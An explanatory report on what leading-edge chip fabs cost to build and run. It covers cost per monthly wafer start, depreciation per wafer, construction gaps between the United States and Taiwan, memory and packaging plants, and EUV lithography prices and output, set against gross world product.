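# The Cost of Advanced Chip Factories and Its Share of World Output

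## What a chip factory is and how its cost is measured

A semiconductor fabrication plant, or fab, is a factory that makes computer chips on thin discs of silicon. The newest fabs, which produce the processors that train and run AI models, cost tens of billions of dollars each. They all depend on one Dutch company, ASML, for the machines that print the finest circuit patterns. Only a few firms can run such a fab. The largest is Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC), which makes chips that other companies design.

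Demand for AI chips has outrun supply for several years, so how fast the world builds fabs directly affects how fast it adds computing power. Yet even the most expensive fab costs a tiny fraction of world economic output. This leaves open whether expansion is limited by a shortage of money, chipmakers' reluctance to risk it, or the time it takes to turn money into working capacity.

### From the lithography machine to the data center

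An AI chip starts as a blank wafer, a polished silicon disc 300 millimeters across. Inside the fab's cleanroom, where filters keep dust out of the air, machines lay a thin film on the wafer, print a pattern on it with light, etch material away along the pattern and polish the surface flat. They repeat this cycle for each layer. Only ASML makes the machines that print the finest layers, which use extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light. Each patterned layer needs a mask, a plate that carries the design. The consultancy BCG found in a 2023 analysis that the number of mask layers has typically risen by 5 to 15 percent from one major chip generation to the next, which means more steps, more machines and a larger cleanroom. A finished wafer carries dozens of copies of a large AI processor, and a saw cuts them apart.

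TSMC does most of this work for AI processors, which are logic chips, meaning they calculate rather than store data. A processor also needs fast memory close by. SK hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States make this high-bandwidth memory (HBM) in their own fabs, as stacks of memory chips. Advanced packaging then joins the processors and the memory stacks into one unit. TSMC dominates this step too, with a method called CoWoS. According to *AI Chip Components*, a set of estimates from the research group Epoch AI, logic wafers, CoWoS and HBM are the three main bottlenecks in AI chip production, and all three have been in short supply since 2023. The estimates also show that at the end of September 2025, some of Nvidia's Blackwell processors had used logic wafers but no packaging capacity or memory, because they had not yet reached the packaging step.

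After packaging, server makers mount the units on boards and fit them into racks with ordinary processors, networking equipment, power supplies and cooling. The racks go into a data center.

Payments move through the chip supply chain in the opposite direction to the goods. Hyperscalers, the largest cloud companies, such as Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta, pay for data centers and the servers in them. Much of the server money goes to the company that designed the chips, most often Nvidia, either directly or through the firm that assembles the servers. Nvidia owns no fabs, so it pays TSMC for wafers and packaging. It also pays memory makers for HBM. TSMC pays ASML, other toolmakers and construction firms, and most of that money is due before TSMC sells any wafers from the new fab. Google and Amazon also design their own AI chips, and for those chips the designer and the final buyer are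 the same company.

The company that pays for a fab usually sells to other companies, which in turn sell to the buyers whose demand justifies the fab. In TSMC's *Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026), the chief executive, C.C. Wei, said that the company's "customers' customers" are mainly cloud service providers and that TSMC plans its capacity with them as well as with its direct customers.

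Epoch AI estimates that producing the AI chips designed by Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon cost roughly $53 billion in 2025. This includes logic, packaging, memory and small parts such as boards. It excludes the designers' profit and the networking, storage, cooling, power equipment, buildings and land that a working data center needs.

### The units of measurement

The industry names its chip generations in nanometers, though the names no longer correspond to any length on the chip. The leading edge is the newest generation in volume production, which in 2026 means the 3 nm and 2 nm classes. In the third quarter of 2026, 2 nm accounted for 8 percent of TSMC's wafer revenue and 3 nm for 33 percent, according to a Chinese report, 金融界's *台积电第三季度净利润创新高，2026年全年美元营收同比增速预期上调至约44%* (2026). TSMC often reports a broader category, "advanced" technologies, which covers 7 nm and below and made up 79 percent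 of wafer revenue that quarter, nearly twice the share of 2 nm and 3 nm combined.

A fab's capacity is measured in wafer starts per month, the number of wafers it can begin processing each month. Two fabs with the same capacity can produce considerably different numbers of usable chips, because output also depends on the size of the chips and on the yield, the share of chips that work.

Capital expenditure, or capex, is spending on buildings and equipment that last for years. Wages, electricity, chemicals and repairs are running costs. A company pays for a machine around the time it buys it, but accountants spread the price over the machine's useful life, and the amount counted each year is called depreciation. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026), a quarterly tally of cloud companies' spending, reports that Google currently depreciates servers and networking equipment over six years and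 data centers over seven to 40 years. On that schedule, $6 billion of servers reduces reported profit by $1 billion a year for six years. A company can therefore report a profit in a quarter when it spends more cash than it takes in. Google's free cash flow, the cash left from operations after capex, was minus $9.1 billion in the third quarter of 2026, mainly because of capex.

Capital intensity is a company's capex divided by its revenue over the same period, and it can be used to compare companies of different sizes. TSMC spent $13.8 billion on capex in that quarter and had $46.7 billion in revenue, a capital intensity of about 30 percent.

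Wafer fab equipment (WFE) means the machines that process wafers, not the building around them. The trade association SEMI, the usual source of WFE statistics, also counts mask-making equipment and some fab facilities equipment. Its total for 2025 was $116.9 billion, and it forecasts $143.9 billion for 2026.

### One fab, one industry, one year of data centers

People discussing chip investment mix up three sums of very different size: the cost of one chip factory, the chip industry's yearly capital spending, and yearly spending on AI data centers.

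A single leading-edge fab costs on the order of $25 billion. As a rough check, TSMC added $100 billion to its Arizona investment in July 2026, and Wei told analysts that the money would probably pay for "four or more" additional fabs, including packaging plants. That averages $25 billion or less per plant, though a plant that processes wafers probably costs more than one that only packages chips. BCG estimated $35 billion to $43 billion for a fab completed in 2026, but that figure is the total cost of ownership over ten years, which includes labor, materials, power and maintenance as well as construction and tools.

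SEMI forecasts that sales of all chipmaking equipment will reach $165 billion in 2026, according to PCD&F's *Chip equipment sales to reach record $229B by 2028*. SEMI put 2025 sales at $135 billion. Besides wafer fab equipment (WFE), the forecast includes about $15 billion of test equipment and $6 billion of assembly and packaging equipment. It omits buildings and cleanrooms, so the industry's total capital spending is probably closer to $200 billion a year, or above it. Only part of this spending is for AI, since the figures also cover machines that make chips for cars, phones and washing machines.

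TSMC has budgeted $60 billion to $64 billion for 2026. It plans to put 70 to 80 percent of that into advanced process technologies, about 10 percent into specialty chips and the rest mainly into packaging, testing and masks. *台积电法说会* (张), a Chinese account of the company's October earnings call, reports nearly 25 construction projects under way worldwide.

Data centers cost several times more still. Fitzgerald puts the combined 2026 capex plans of Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta at $720 billion to $740 billion. Chang (2026), in *AI spending surge puts tech giants’ cash flow under scrutiny*, also puts the total at over $720 billion and says it is nearly three times the level of two years earlier.

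This total is only a rough measure of spending on AI data centers. It includes some spending that has little to do with AI. Amazon's cloud division accounted for $51.1 billion of the $78.7 billion the company spent in the third quarter, and much of the rest went to its retail business. The total also leaves out smaller cloud companies, Chinese ones, and data centers that outside partners finance. Meta has committed to only 20 percent of the expected $41 billion cost of two projects in Louisiana and Texas, and will rent the finished facilities. Even with these errors, spending on AI data centers is on the order of several hundred billion dollars a year.

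The sums also overlap, so adding them together can count the same spending twice. The cost of one fab is part of the industry's capex, spread over the years in which the fab is built and equipped. The data center figure already includes purchases of AI chips. It does not include fab capex, although part of the price of every chip goes toward the cost of the fab that made it.

### Stock and flow

Capex on a fab buys a flow of chips (a quantity per unit of time, such as the number of processors made each year), whereas capex on filling a data center buys a stock (a quantity that exists at one moment, such as the number of AI processors in service).

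Take an imaginary fab that makes one million AI processors a year. After six years, six million are in service. The chipmaker has paid for the fab once, while the cloud companies have paid for six separate batches of processors, along with the servers, memory, power equipment and cooling that go with each batch. Now suppose that a processor leaves service after six years, the useful life that Google assigns to its servers. From the seventh year on, each new million only replaces an old million. With steady production the stock settles at yearly output multiplied by lifetime:

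chips in service = chips made per year × years in service

In this case that is six million, and it stops growing there unless someone builds another fab, increases the existing one's output or keeps the chips running longer. The cost of a fab should therefore be compared with many years of data center spending. Comparing it with a single year's spending makes the fab look far more expensive, relative to the hardware it supports, than it is.

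A fab continues to cost money after it is built. It uses materials, electricity and spare parts, and BCG expected all of these costs to rise with the number of process steps. Its machines also need refitting when the product changes. TSMC, for example, is converting 5 nm tools in Taiwan to 3 nm production, which keeps older equipment useful but costs money. Some parts of a data center, meanwhile, will outlast several generations of processors. In the third quarter of 2026, about 65 percent of Google's spending on technical infrastructure went to servers and networking, and the other 35 percent, which includes these longer-lasting parts, went to data centers.

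Capex and the sales it produces also fall in different years. Focus Taiwan's *TSMC raises 2026 sales growth forecast to 44%, leaves capex unchanged* (2026) reports that in October 2026 the company raised its forecast for that year's sales growth but not for its capex. TSMC's 2026 sales come almost entirely from fabs and tools it bought earlier, while much of its 2026 capex pays for later output. For example, 张 reports that the building for TSMC's second Arizona fab is complete, that crews are installing the equipment, and that TSMC expects volume production in the third quarter of 2027.

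### World output as a yardstick

Gross world product (GWP) is the value of everything the world produces in a year, or the sum of all countries' gross domestic products. The total depends on how each country's figure is converted to a common currency. The April edition of the IMF's *World Economic Outlook* (2026) projected world output for 2026 at $126.3 trillion at market exchange rates and $222.8 trillion at purchasing-power parity. The IMF's October forecasts raise the market-rate figure to just over $128 trillion, according to Voronoi's *The $128 Trillion Global Economy* (2026).

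Purchasing-power rates are the exchange rates at which the same basket of goods would cost the same everywhere. A haircut or a month's rent costs fewer dollars in India than in the United States, so conversion at purchasing-power rates values Indian output above its market price. This correction is right for comparing living standards, but it suits chip investment poorly. A buyer in India pays roughly what a buyer in Texas pays for an EUV machine or an AI processor, and has to obtain the dollars or euros at the market rate. Such goods make up a growing part of international trade, and the World Bank's *Global trade growth in 2026* names trade in goods that enable AI as a major driver of the acceleration in world trade since 2023. An outlay of $100 billion equals about 0.08 percent of world output at market rates but about 0.045 percent at purchasing-power rates.

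Market exchange rates are the better choice for goods that trade in dollars, although there are two arguments for purchasing-power conversion. Every fab's cost includes concrete, construction labor and electricity, which have local prices. Market rates also move for reasons unrelated to production. TSMC's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was 50.9 percent higher than a year earlier in Taiwan dollars but only 41.2 percent higher in US dollars, entirely because of the exchange rate. That shift amounts to about 7 percent in a year, though, whereas purchasing-power conversion increases measured world output by some 76 percent.

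## What a leading-edge fab costs to build

In 2023 the consultancy International Business Strategies (IBS) estimated that a fab able to start 50,000 wafers a month would cost about $28 billion at 2 nm and about $20 billion at 3 nm (Tom's Hardware, *Firm predicts it will cost $28 billion to build a 2nm fab*). The estimate is a useful starting point because it gives a capacity along with the cost, which chipmakers rarely do when they announce a project. But IBS made it about two years before TSMC began volume production at 2 nm, and later projects suggest that the 2 nm figure is too low, at least for the United States.

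### Where the money goes

Process tools, the machines that work on the wafers, account for 70 to 80 percent of a modern fab's cost, according to Quartz (2026), which cites an analysis by Construction Physics. Lithography tools alone can account for about 20 percent of the total. Etch and deposition tools, which remove material and lay down films, take an estimated 40 to 50 percent of the equipment budget. Close to two-thirds of the building's cost goes to services such as ventilation, exhaust and ultra-pure water.

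The table below applies these shares to the $28 billion estimate, with tools at 75 percent of the total. The figure for inspection and other tools is what remains of the tool budget after subtracting the other two tool lines, so any errors in those lines affect it too.

| Item | Share of total | Cost in a $28 billion fab |
|---|---|---|
| Lithography tools | 20% | $5.6 billion |
| Etch and deposition tools | 30–38% | $8.4–10.5 billion |
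| Inspection, cleaning, polishing and other tools | 17–25% | $4.9–7.0 billion |
| Cleanroom air, water, exhaust and other services | about 17% | $4.7 billion |
| Shell and the rest of the building | about 8% | $2.3 billion |
| Land | well under 1% | tens of millions of dollars |

Land accounts for very little of a fab's cost. SpaceX, Tesla and xAI are planning a chip complex in Texas called Terafab, and SpaceX's *Project Description*, part of an application for tax relief, lists 7,171 acres with a total appraised value of $25.4 million. The planned investment is $55 billion to $119 billion. Tax appraisals of farmland can be far below sale prices (one 70-acre parcel on the list is appraised at $4,060), but even at 20 times its appraised value, the land would cost less than 1 percent of $55 billion.

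The shell of a fab costs more than an ordinary factory's because vibration ruins wafers. According to Silicon Saxony, designers often anchor the lowest level to rock with piles dozens of feet long, then separate the cleanroom from the rest of the building with joints and springs. They also avoid pillars in the cleanroom, which frees floor space but makes the structure more expensive. Still, the bare building is a small part of the construction cost. The Texas Department of Licensing and Regulation's *Architectural Barriers Project Details Page* (2022) lists a three-story, 1.2-million-square-foot fabrication building in Taylor, Texas, at an estimated $300 million. Samsung's construction budget for its Taylor fab is $6 billion. The entry may cover only part of the works, but most of the $6 billion clearly goes to other things.

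Much of the facility's cost goes to services such as clean air, power, gas and water. The most advanced cleanrooms allow no more than ten particles per cubic meter of air, so filters often cover the whole ceiling. In a talk reported by Semiconductor Digest, Herbert Blaschitz of Exyte, a firm that has worked on close to 300 fabs, said a large new fab costs more than $20 billion, including $4 billion to $6 billion for the facility. It can have 40,000 square meters of cleanroom and 2,000 process tools, each with about 50 connections to power, gas, water, exhaust and other lines, or about 100,000 connections in total. Dividing the rest of the money among the tools gives an average of $7 million to $8 million each, although a single EUV machine costs around $200 million or more.

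*TSMC Overseas Fabs* (Patel, Lee and Koch, 2025) describes how TSMC divides the work of building a fab. Contractors first put up the foundation, steel frame and outer walls, then install the cleanroom with its mechanical, electrical and piping systems, and finally connect the tools. TSMC takes separate bids for each package of work, whereas other chipmakers often hire one contractor to deliver the whole plant.

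American projects spend a smaller share on tools than is assumed in the table. Samsung's plan for Taylor allots $11 billion of its $17 billion total to machinery, or 65 percent. TSMC's application for tax relief on a possible fab campus in Brazos County, Texas, became public in November 2026. Downing (2026), in *TSMC’s $22.6 billion Texas plan wouldn’t make 2nm-or-better chips until 2031*, reports that tools and equipment account for $14 billion, or 62 percent of the total. Buildings cost more in the United States than in Asia, while tools cost about the same, which probably explains most of the difference.

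### Cost per monthly wafer start

To compare fabs of different sizes, divide the cost by the number of wafers the fab can start each month:

$28 billion ÷ 50,000 = $560,000 per monthly wafer start

The 3 nm estimate works out to $400,000 per monthly wafer start. A newer estimate, in Tom's Hardware's *TSMC commits another $100 billion to Arizona*, is that a 2 nm fab module with about 20,000 wafer starts a month costs $25 billion to $35 billion to build and equip. That is $1.25 million to $1.75 million per monthly start, or two to three times the IBS figure. TechSpot gives the same range, but its estimate may not be independent.

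Announced project costs are a partial test of what a fab costs to build. Community Impact (2022) reported Samsung's applications for new fabs in Texas, and Fastmarkets reported TSMC's 2024 plan for Arizona. TSMC's July 2026 addition of four facilities brings the total to 12 facilities for $265 billion, according to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Trump Administration Secures an Additional $100 Billion U.S. Semiconductor Manufacturing Investment* (2026).

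| Date of figure | Project | Total cost | Average per plant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | Samsung, first Taylor fab | $17 billion | $17 billion |
| 2022 | Samsung, two fabs proposed for Austin | $24.5 billion | $12 billion |
| 2022 | Samsung, nine more fabs proposed for Taylor | over $167 billion | $19 billion |
| 2024 | TSMC, three Arizona fabs | over $65 billion | $22 billion |
| 2026 | TSMC, four more Arizona plants | $100 billion | $25 billion |
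| 2026 | TSMC, proposed Texas campus | $22.6 billion | $22.6 billion or less |

Most of these totals are for planned spending. TSMC broke ground on its fifth Arizona fab only on December 4, 2026, as GeekRadar's *TSMC breaks ground on its fifth Arizona fab* (2026) reports, and it has not decided whether to build in Texas. The totals also cover different things. TSMC's 2026 addition includes packaging plants, and GeekRadar's *Why a Texas school district has a say* (2026) describes the Texas project as "one or more" fabs.

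The averages are near or below the bottom of the $25 billion to $35 billion range. Capacity is harder to establish because fabs have no standard size. TSMC says its advanced fabs have about twice the cleanroom area of a standard logic fab, in a statement published by I-Connect007 as *TSMC Arizona, U.S. Department of Commerce Announce up to US$6.6 Billion*. The encyclopedia article *TSMC Arizona* lists a planned capacity of 30,000 wafers a month for the first Arizona fab. A $25 billion fab of that size would cost about $830,000 per monthly wafer start. The Texas campus would match the IBS figure if it could start about 40,000 wafers a month, and would cost twice as much per start with half that capacity.

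TSMC's budget suggests that its Taiwanese fabs cost less than $1.25 million per monthly wafer start. Patel and Koch (2024) say in *Clash of the Foundries* that TSMC typically builds capacity for more than 100,000 wafer starts a month in the first few years of a new generation. At $1.5 million each, 100,000 starts would cost $150 billion, or about three years of spending at the $42 billion to $51 billion TSMC plans for advanced processes in 2026. That budget also has to pay for 3 nm expansion and preparations for later generations. At $560,000 each, the same capacity would cost $56 billion. A monthly start of 2 nm capacity probably costs about $0.8 million to $1.75 million in the United States and less in Taiwan, perhaps not far above the IBS estimate.

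### Depreciation per wafer

A fab's cost matters to the price of a chip through depreciation. Suppose that TSMC spreads the $28 billion evenly over five years and runs the fab at full capacity, which is 600,000 wafers a year:

$28 billion ÷ 5 years = $5.6 billion a year

$5.6 billion ÷ 600,000 wafers = about $9,300 per wafer

Dividing the cost per monthly wafer start by 60, the number of months in five years, gives the depreciation per wafer at full capacity.

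TSMC does not publish wafer prices. The Tom's Hardware article *TSMC's 2nm process will reportedly get another price hike*, citing the Taiwanese newspaper China Times, reports prices of more than $30,000 for a 2 nm wafer, about $18,500 for a 3 nm wafer and about $15,000 for a 4 nm or 5 nm wafer. At $30,000, depreciation is 31 percent of the price of a 2 nm wafer. For the 3 nm fab, depreciation is about $6,700 per wafer, or 36 percent of the price. If these estimates are right, TSMC's prices have risen faster than the cost of its fabs.

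Depreciation per wafer depends heavily on how full the fab is. At 60 percent utilization, the fab produces 360,000 wafers a year, but annual depreciation is still $5.6 billion. That is about $15,600 per wafer, or 52 percent of the price. Revenue falls from $18 billion to $10.8 billion a year. The fab saves on chemicals and some electricity, but it cannot return the tools, so a chipmaker that builds too much capacity loses far more than it would if its costs varied with output.

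At the higher 2026 costs, a 20,000-wafer module costing $25 billion to $35 billion has depreciation of $20,800 to $29,200 per wafer at full capacity, which is most or nearly all of a $30,000 price. At 60 percent utilization, depreciation alone would exceed the price. These figures cannot describe TSMC's typical fab, because the company's gross margin, the share of revenue left after production costs, was 67.7 percent in the second quarter of 2026. Production costs, including depreciation, therefore took less than a third of revenue. Older fabs raise the average margin, but a company whose newest fabs barely covered their depreciation would have little reason to expand as fast as TSMC has.

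The five-year schedule also overstates the cost of the building. If a quarter of the $28 billion went to a building with a 20-year life, depreciation in the first five years would be about $7,600 per wafer instead of $9,300. From the sixth year, when the tools are fully depreciated but often still working, it would drop to about $600. Companies that already own such fabs therefore have an advantage over newcomers, as both TechInsights' *The Chip Insider®* and the McKinsey Global Institute point out. An established producer can make money at prices too low for a newcomer to recover its investment.

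### Why each generation costs more

IBS attributed the increase from $20 billion to $28 billion to the additional EUV machines a 2 nm fab needs to maintain 50,000 wafer starts a month. Each machine can expose a limited number of wafers an hour, and every EUV layer requires at least one pass through a machine. If a new design needs 25 passes instead of 20, the fab needs 25 percent more machines for the same output. Very fine layers can require double patterning, which prints one layer in two exposures and doubles the machine time for that layer.

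Each extra layer also needs time on the deposition, etch, cleaning and inspection tools. Patel and Koch estimate that the tools for a single critical layer at a very large fab cost in the low hundreds of millions of dollars. BCG found that each major generation adds 5 to 15 percent more mask layers, which would raise costs considerably even if no tool became more expensive.

New transistor designs add further steps. A transistor is a switch in which an electrode called the gate controls the current through a channel. In the FinFET design that chipmakers used through the 3 nm generation, the channel is an upright fin with the gate on three sides. The 2 nm generation uses a gate-all-around design, in which the channel is a stack of thin sheets and the gate surrounds each one. The surrounding gate controls the current better, but the fab has to grow the stack and then etch out the material between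 the sheets so the gate can fill the gaps.

The next change is backside power delivery. Current chips carry both power and signals through a dozen or more layers of metal wiring above the transistors. The new method moves the power wiring to the other side of the wafer. The fab finishes the front, flips the wafer, bonds it to a support, grinds it thin and builds the power wiring on the back. According to Patel and Koch, this increases the total layer count by up to 20 percent. Moving the power wiring also relieves crowding on the front, so the fab can use coarser, cheaper patterns for some layers there, and the cost need not rise by the full 20 percent. TSMC's first 2 nm process does not use backside power, but its successor, A16, does. The 2 nm figures therefore probably understate the cost of TSMC's next fabs.

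A newer process also fits more transistors on each wafer, which offsets part of the extra cost. But Tom's Hardware reports an average density gain of only about 15 percent from 3 nm to 2 nm, while the IBS estimates imply a 40 percent rise in the cost per monthly wafer start. The capital needed to produce a given number of transistors a month therefore rose by about 22 percent. The newer chips also use less power and run faster, which is valuable to customers whose data centers have a limited power supply.

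### Rock's law

Rock's law, named after the investor Arthur Rock, is the rule of thumb that the cost of a chip factory doubles about every four years. It fits the long-run record well. Quartz puts the cost at about $4 million in the early 1970s and roughly $14 billion by 2015. That is nearly 12 doublings in about 43 years, or one every 3.7 years.

The rule has failed since then. Another 11 years of doubling every four years would have brought the cost to about $94 billion in 2026. Even the high estimates for a 2 nm module are $25 billion to $35 billion, which implies a doubling time of 8 to 13 years. TSMC's earlier $165 billion commitment to Arizona was for six fabs, two packaging plants and a research center, an average of about $18 billion per facility, although Quartz treats the total as a match for the rule. Costs have also grown more slowly than the rule predicts since 2022. Starting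 from Samsung's $17 billion for its first Taylor fab, Rock's law would predict $34 billion by 2026, but TSMC's newest American projects average $25 billion or less per plant.

Part of the explanation is that companies choose how large a fab to build. They can add capacity in modules of 20,000 or 30,000 wafer starts a month and spread the investment over several years, so the price of one module is a poor guide to the cost of production capacity. The cost per monthly start is a better measure, and it has probably grown faster than the cost per fab. The 40 percent increase from 3 nm to 2 nm, over about three years, corresponds to doubling every six years. If the highest 2026 figures are right, the cost per start has more than doubled since the IBS estimate and is rising at least as fast as Rock's law predicts. But those figures come from different estimators and places, so they are weak evidence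 of a trend.

### Taiwan, the United States, Europe and China

TSMC's chief financial officer, Wendell Huang, has said that building a fab costs roughly four to five times as much in the United States as in Taiwan, according to TrendForce's *TSMC’s $265B U.S. Bet* (2026). The McKinsey Global Institute found a smaller gap for fabs that make 400,000 wafers a year with an older 28 nm process. Construction of these fabs, excluding equipment, costs at least twice as much in Europe and the United States as in Taiwan. McKinsey attributes the gap to longer working hours in Asia and to stricter Western regulation, which can force companies to use more expensive designs. BCG adds that workers with the right experience are scarce because few fabs were built in the United States and parts of Europe in the years before 2023.

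The gap applies to construction but not to tools, so the total cost differs much less. The project in TSMC's Texas application includes $14 billion of tools and equipment and $8.6 billion of other costs. If all the other costs were construction, and construction cost a quarter to a fifth as much in Taiwan, the same project there would cost about $16 billion, and the American premium would be around 40 percent. With McKinsey's factor of two, the premium would be about 23 percent.

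Tariffs can widen the gap. TechInsights calculated in 2025 that new American tariffs would raise the cost of importing a module for High-NA EUV, the newer version of EUV that prints finer features, from $500 million to $604 million.

In McKinsey's comparison of running costs, labor makes up less than 10 percent of the cost of a wafer in Taiwan but accounts for about half of the cost difference between Taiwan and the United States, mainly because American wages are higher. It accounts for more than 35 percent of the difference between Taiwan and Germany. Industrial energy costs 30 percent more in Germany than in Taiwan, while power costs 40 percent less in the United States and 20 percent less in mainland China. Chinese wages are slightly below Taiwan's, but Taiwanese workers produce roughly 30 percent more per hour, so labor costs less per wafer in Taiwan.

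McKinsey's 28 nm figures probably overstate labor's share of costs at the leading edge, where the tools cost far more. TechPowerUp puts labor at less than 2 percent of a wafer's cost in a modern fab, and Zuhair reports an estimate that wafers from TSMC's Arizona site cost only about 10 percent more than those from Taiwan.

Construction costs four to five times as high are compatible with a 10 percent gap per wafer because they are spread over many wafers. The extra construction cost in the Texas example is $6.5 billion to $6.9 billion. Over a building life of 20 years, that adds only about $700 per wafer if the fab starts 40,000 wafers a month, or $1,400 if it starts 20,000. Some cleanroom systems wear out sooner, and a ten-year life would double these amounts, but the extra depreciation would still be less than a tenth of a $30,000 wafer price. The company needs the extra billions at the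 start, however, so a fab's location affects the money needed for expansion much more than the eventual price of chips.

All of this assumes that the fab runs at full capacity. Wccftech, a less reliable source, reports that depreciation per wafer is four times as high in the United States as in Taiwan, partly because the American fab makes far fewer wafers. The first Arizona fab began production at 10,000 wafers a month. If TSMC had by then installed all the tools for the planned 30,000 wafers a month, depreciation per wafer would have been three times what it would be at full capacity.

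TSMC set up an earlier American fab, WaferTech, in Washington State in 1996. Patel and colleagues write that it took four years to bring operations under control. Profit margins on identical products remained 20 to 25 percent below those in Taiwan. TSMC expects a milder effect from its current expansion. It told investors in July 2026 that overseas fabs would reduce the whole company's gross margin by 2 to 3 percentage points at first and by 3 to 4 points later.

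Subsidies can close the gap in operating costs between fabs in different countries, but they don't make a fab cheaper to build. TSMC and its partners are building a fab in Germany with public support worth about half of the announced investment. When McKinsey applied similar support to its model, the modeled cost of a German wafer fell from about $4,000 to $3,000, close to the Taiwanese level. The tax relief that TSMC seeks in Texas is much smaller, at a state-estimated $354 million over 20 years, or 1.6 percent of the project's cost. WinFuture reports that TSMC nevertheless called the relief essential to its decision.

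China's costs are harder to compare. McKinsey describes Chinese subsidies as significant but opaque, with tax rebates, cheap loans, subsidized land and power rebates of up to 50 percent for customers that buy Chinese chips. This support has encouraged so many companies to expand that older-generation chips reportedly sell for 25 to 30 percent less in China than identical ones made elsewhere. These figures don't show what a leading-edge fab would cost in China, where chipmakers cannot buy EUV machines.

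### Memory and packaging plants

HBM and advanced packaging require their own factories, whose costs are less certain than those of logic fabs. In 2022 Micron announced plans to spend up to $100 billion over more than 20 years on four memory fabs in New York State, or up to $25 billion each on average. SK hynix said in April 2024 that its M15X fab in South Korea would eventually cost more than 20 trillion won, then about $14.5 billion. About a quarter of that, 5.3 trillion won, was for construction, similar to the share at logic fabs.

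Neither announcement included a capacity in wafers, so the cost per monthly start depends on an assumption. A $14.5 billion memory fab would cost $290,000 per monthly start at 50,000 wafers a month, or $145,000 at 100,000. Both figures are well below the cost for 2 nm logic, as expected, because memory chips use fewer EUV layers. Depreciation over five years would be roughly $2,400 to $4,800 per wafer. HBM costs more than ordinary memory because the maker needs additional equipment to drill vertical connections through the chips, thin them, stack them and test the stacks.

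The best available figure for packaging comes from an anonymous website. Silicon Wire's *TSMC's $56 Billion Year* estimates that TSMC would spend $5 billion to $11 billion on advanced packaging in 2026 and increase its CoWoS capacity from 75,000–80,000 wafers a month to 120,000–130,000. That is about $90,000 to $275,000 per wafer of added monthly capacity, or $1,500 to $4,600 of depreciation per wafer over five years. Because the spending also covers TSMC's other packaging methods, it biases the estimate for CoWoS upward, but equipment bought in 2025 may have supplied part of the new capacity, which would bias it downward.

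## EUV lithography tools: price, output and supply

Only ASML sells EUV tools, so its yearly output limits how many new leading-edge fabs the industry can equip, however much chipmakers are willing to spend.

### How an EUV tool prints a layer

Before each exposure, a coating machine covers the wafer with photoresist, a chemical that changes where light hits it. The wafer then enters the EUV tool, which prints the pattern as follows:

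1. A generator shoots tiny droplets of molten tin through a vacuum chamber.
2. A laser hits each droplet three times. The first two pulses spread the droplet into the right shape. The third is far more powerful and makes the tin give off light with a wavelength of 13.5 nanometers.
3. A curved mirror collects this light, and further mirrors direct it onto the mask. The tool uses mirrors because glass lenses would absorb EUV light. Air absorbs it too, so the light travels in a vacuum.
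4. The mask reflects the light in the pattern of one chip layer, drawn at four times its final size. Another set of mirrors shrinks the image and focuses it on the wafer.
5. The mask and the wafer move in opposite directions, so that the image sweeps across a field of 26 by 33 millimeters. The tool then shifts the wafer and prints the next field, and repeats this dozens of times until it has covered the wafer.

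Dylan Patel, who heads the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, said in the March 2026 podcast interview *Deep dive on the 3 big bottlenecks to scaling AI compute* that the mask and wafer accelerate at about nine times the force of gravity. Each layer has to line up with the one below to within about 3 nanometers. The errors of the moving parts add up, so most of the parts have to be accurate to less than one nanometer.

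Patel estimates that a 3 nm wafer has about 70 patterned layers, 20 of which need EUV. An EUV tool exposes roughly 75 wafers an hour and runs about 90 percent of the time, or about 590,000 passes a year. At 20 passes per wafer, one tool supports about 2,500 wafer starts a month, so a fab with 50,000 starts a month needs about 20 tools.

### Why older tools need several exposures

The finest pattern that a lithography tool can print in one exposure depends on the wavelength of its light and on its numerical aperture (NA), a measure of how wide a cone of light the optics can gather:

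smallest half-pitch = k × wavelength ÷ NA

The half-pitch is half the distance from one line to the next. The factor k depends on the mask, the resist and the lighting. It cannot go below 0.25 in a single exposure, and 0.3 is a realistic value for difficult layers. Before EUV, the best tools used deep ultraviolet (DUV) light with a wavelength of 193 nanometers, according to a Goldman Sachs interview with its analyst Alexander Duval. The most advanced of these, called immersion tools, use a film of water between the lens and the wafer to increase the NA.

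| Tool | Wavelength | NA | Smallest half-pitch at k = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DUV immersion | 193 nm | 1.35 | 43 nm |
| Standard EUV | 13.5 nm | 0.33 | 12 nm |
| High-NA EUV | 13.5 nm | 0.55 | 7 nm |

A standard EUV tool can print lines 40 nanometers apart in one exposure. A DUV immersion tool can print lines no closer than about 86 nanometers apart, so the fab has to divide the same pattern among three masks, printing every third line with the first and filling in the gaps with the other two. Each exposure needs its own coating and development and usually its own etching step, and each has to line up with the others. Chipmakers can also multiply the number of lines by depositing and etching extra films, but that adds steps as well.

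The saving affects what memory makers buy. On ASML's July 2026 earnings call, chief executive Christophe Fouquet said that memory makers were increasingly replacing multiple exposures with single EUV exposures because these cost less (Benzinga, *ASML Holding Q2 2026 Earnings Call*, 2026). Standard EUV tools now also need multiple exposures for the finest layers. Lines 20 nanometers apart need two exposures on a standard tool but only one on a High-NA tool.

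### What the tools cost

ASML does not publish a price list, but its results for the second quarter of 2026 imply an average price of about €215 million to €265 million for a standard EUV tool, or roughly $240 million to $300 million at $1.10 to $1.15 per euro. EUV system sales that quarter were €3.8 billion, including one High-NA tool. Goldman Sachs put the price of a High-NA tool at €300 million to €400 million shortly before the first deliveries, and subtracting the midpoint of €350 million leaves about €3.45 billion for standard tools. The estimate assumes that this covered 13 to 16 tools, a fifth to a quarter of the roughly 65 standard tools ASML expects to ship in the whole year.

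The High-NA price is less certain because ASML recognizes revenue from very few of these tools and the Goldman Sachs range is several years old. The price may now be higher, since TechInsights' 2025 figure for an imported High-NA module is $500 million before tariffs.

According to Patel, early EUV tools cost about $150 million, and the price will reach $400 million by 2028. Patel argues that ASML has never raised the price by more than the tool has improved. The figures in the interview are roughly consistent with this, since the price rises by a factor of 2.7 while the tool's capabilities have "more than doubled." Future price increases may exceed the improvements. ASML's chief financial officer, Roger Dassen, told analysts in July that strong demand gave the company more freedom on pricing than in the past, although long lead times would delay the effect.

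### Lithography's share of the equipment bill

Based on the cost shares in the previous section, lithography accounts for $5.6 billion, or 27 percent, of the $21 billion tool budget for a $28 billion fab. That figure includes DUV tools, which print about 50 of the 70 layers on a 3 nm wafer. Patel says lithography accounts for about 30 percent of the cost of an advanced logic chip.

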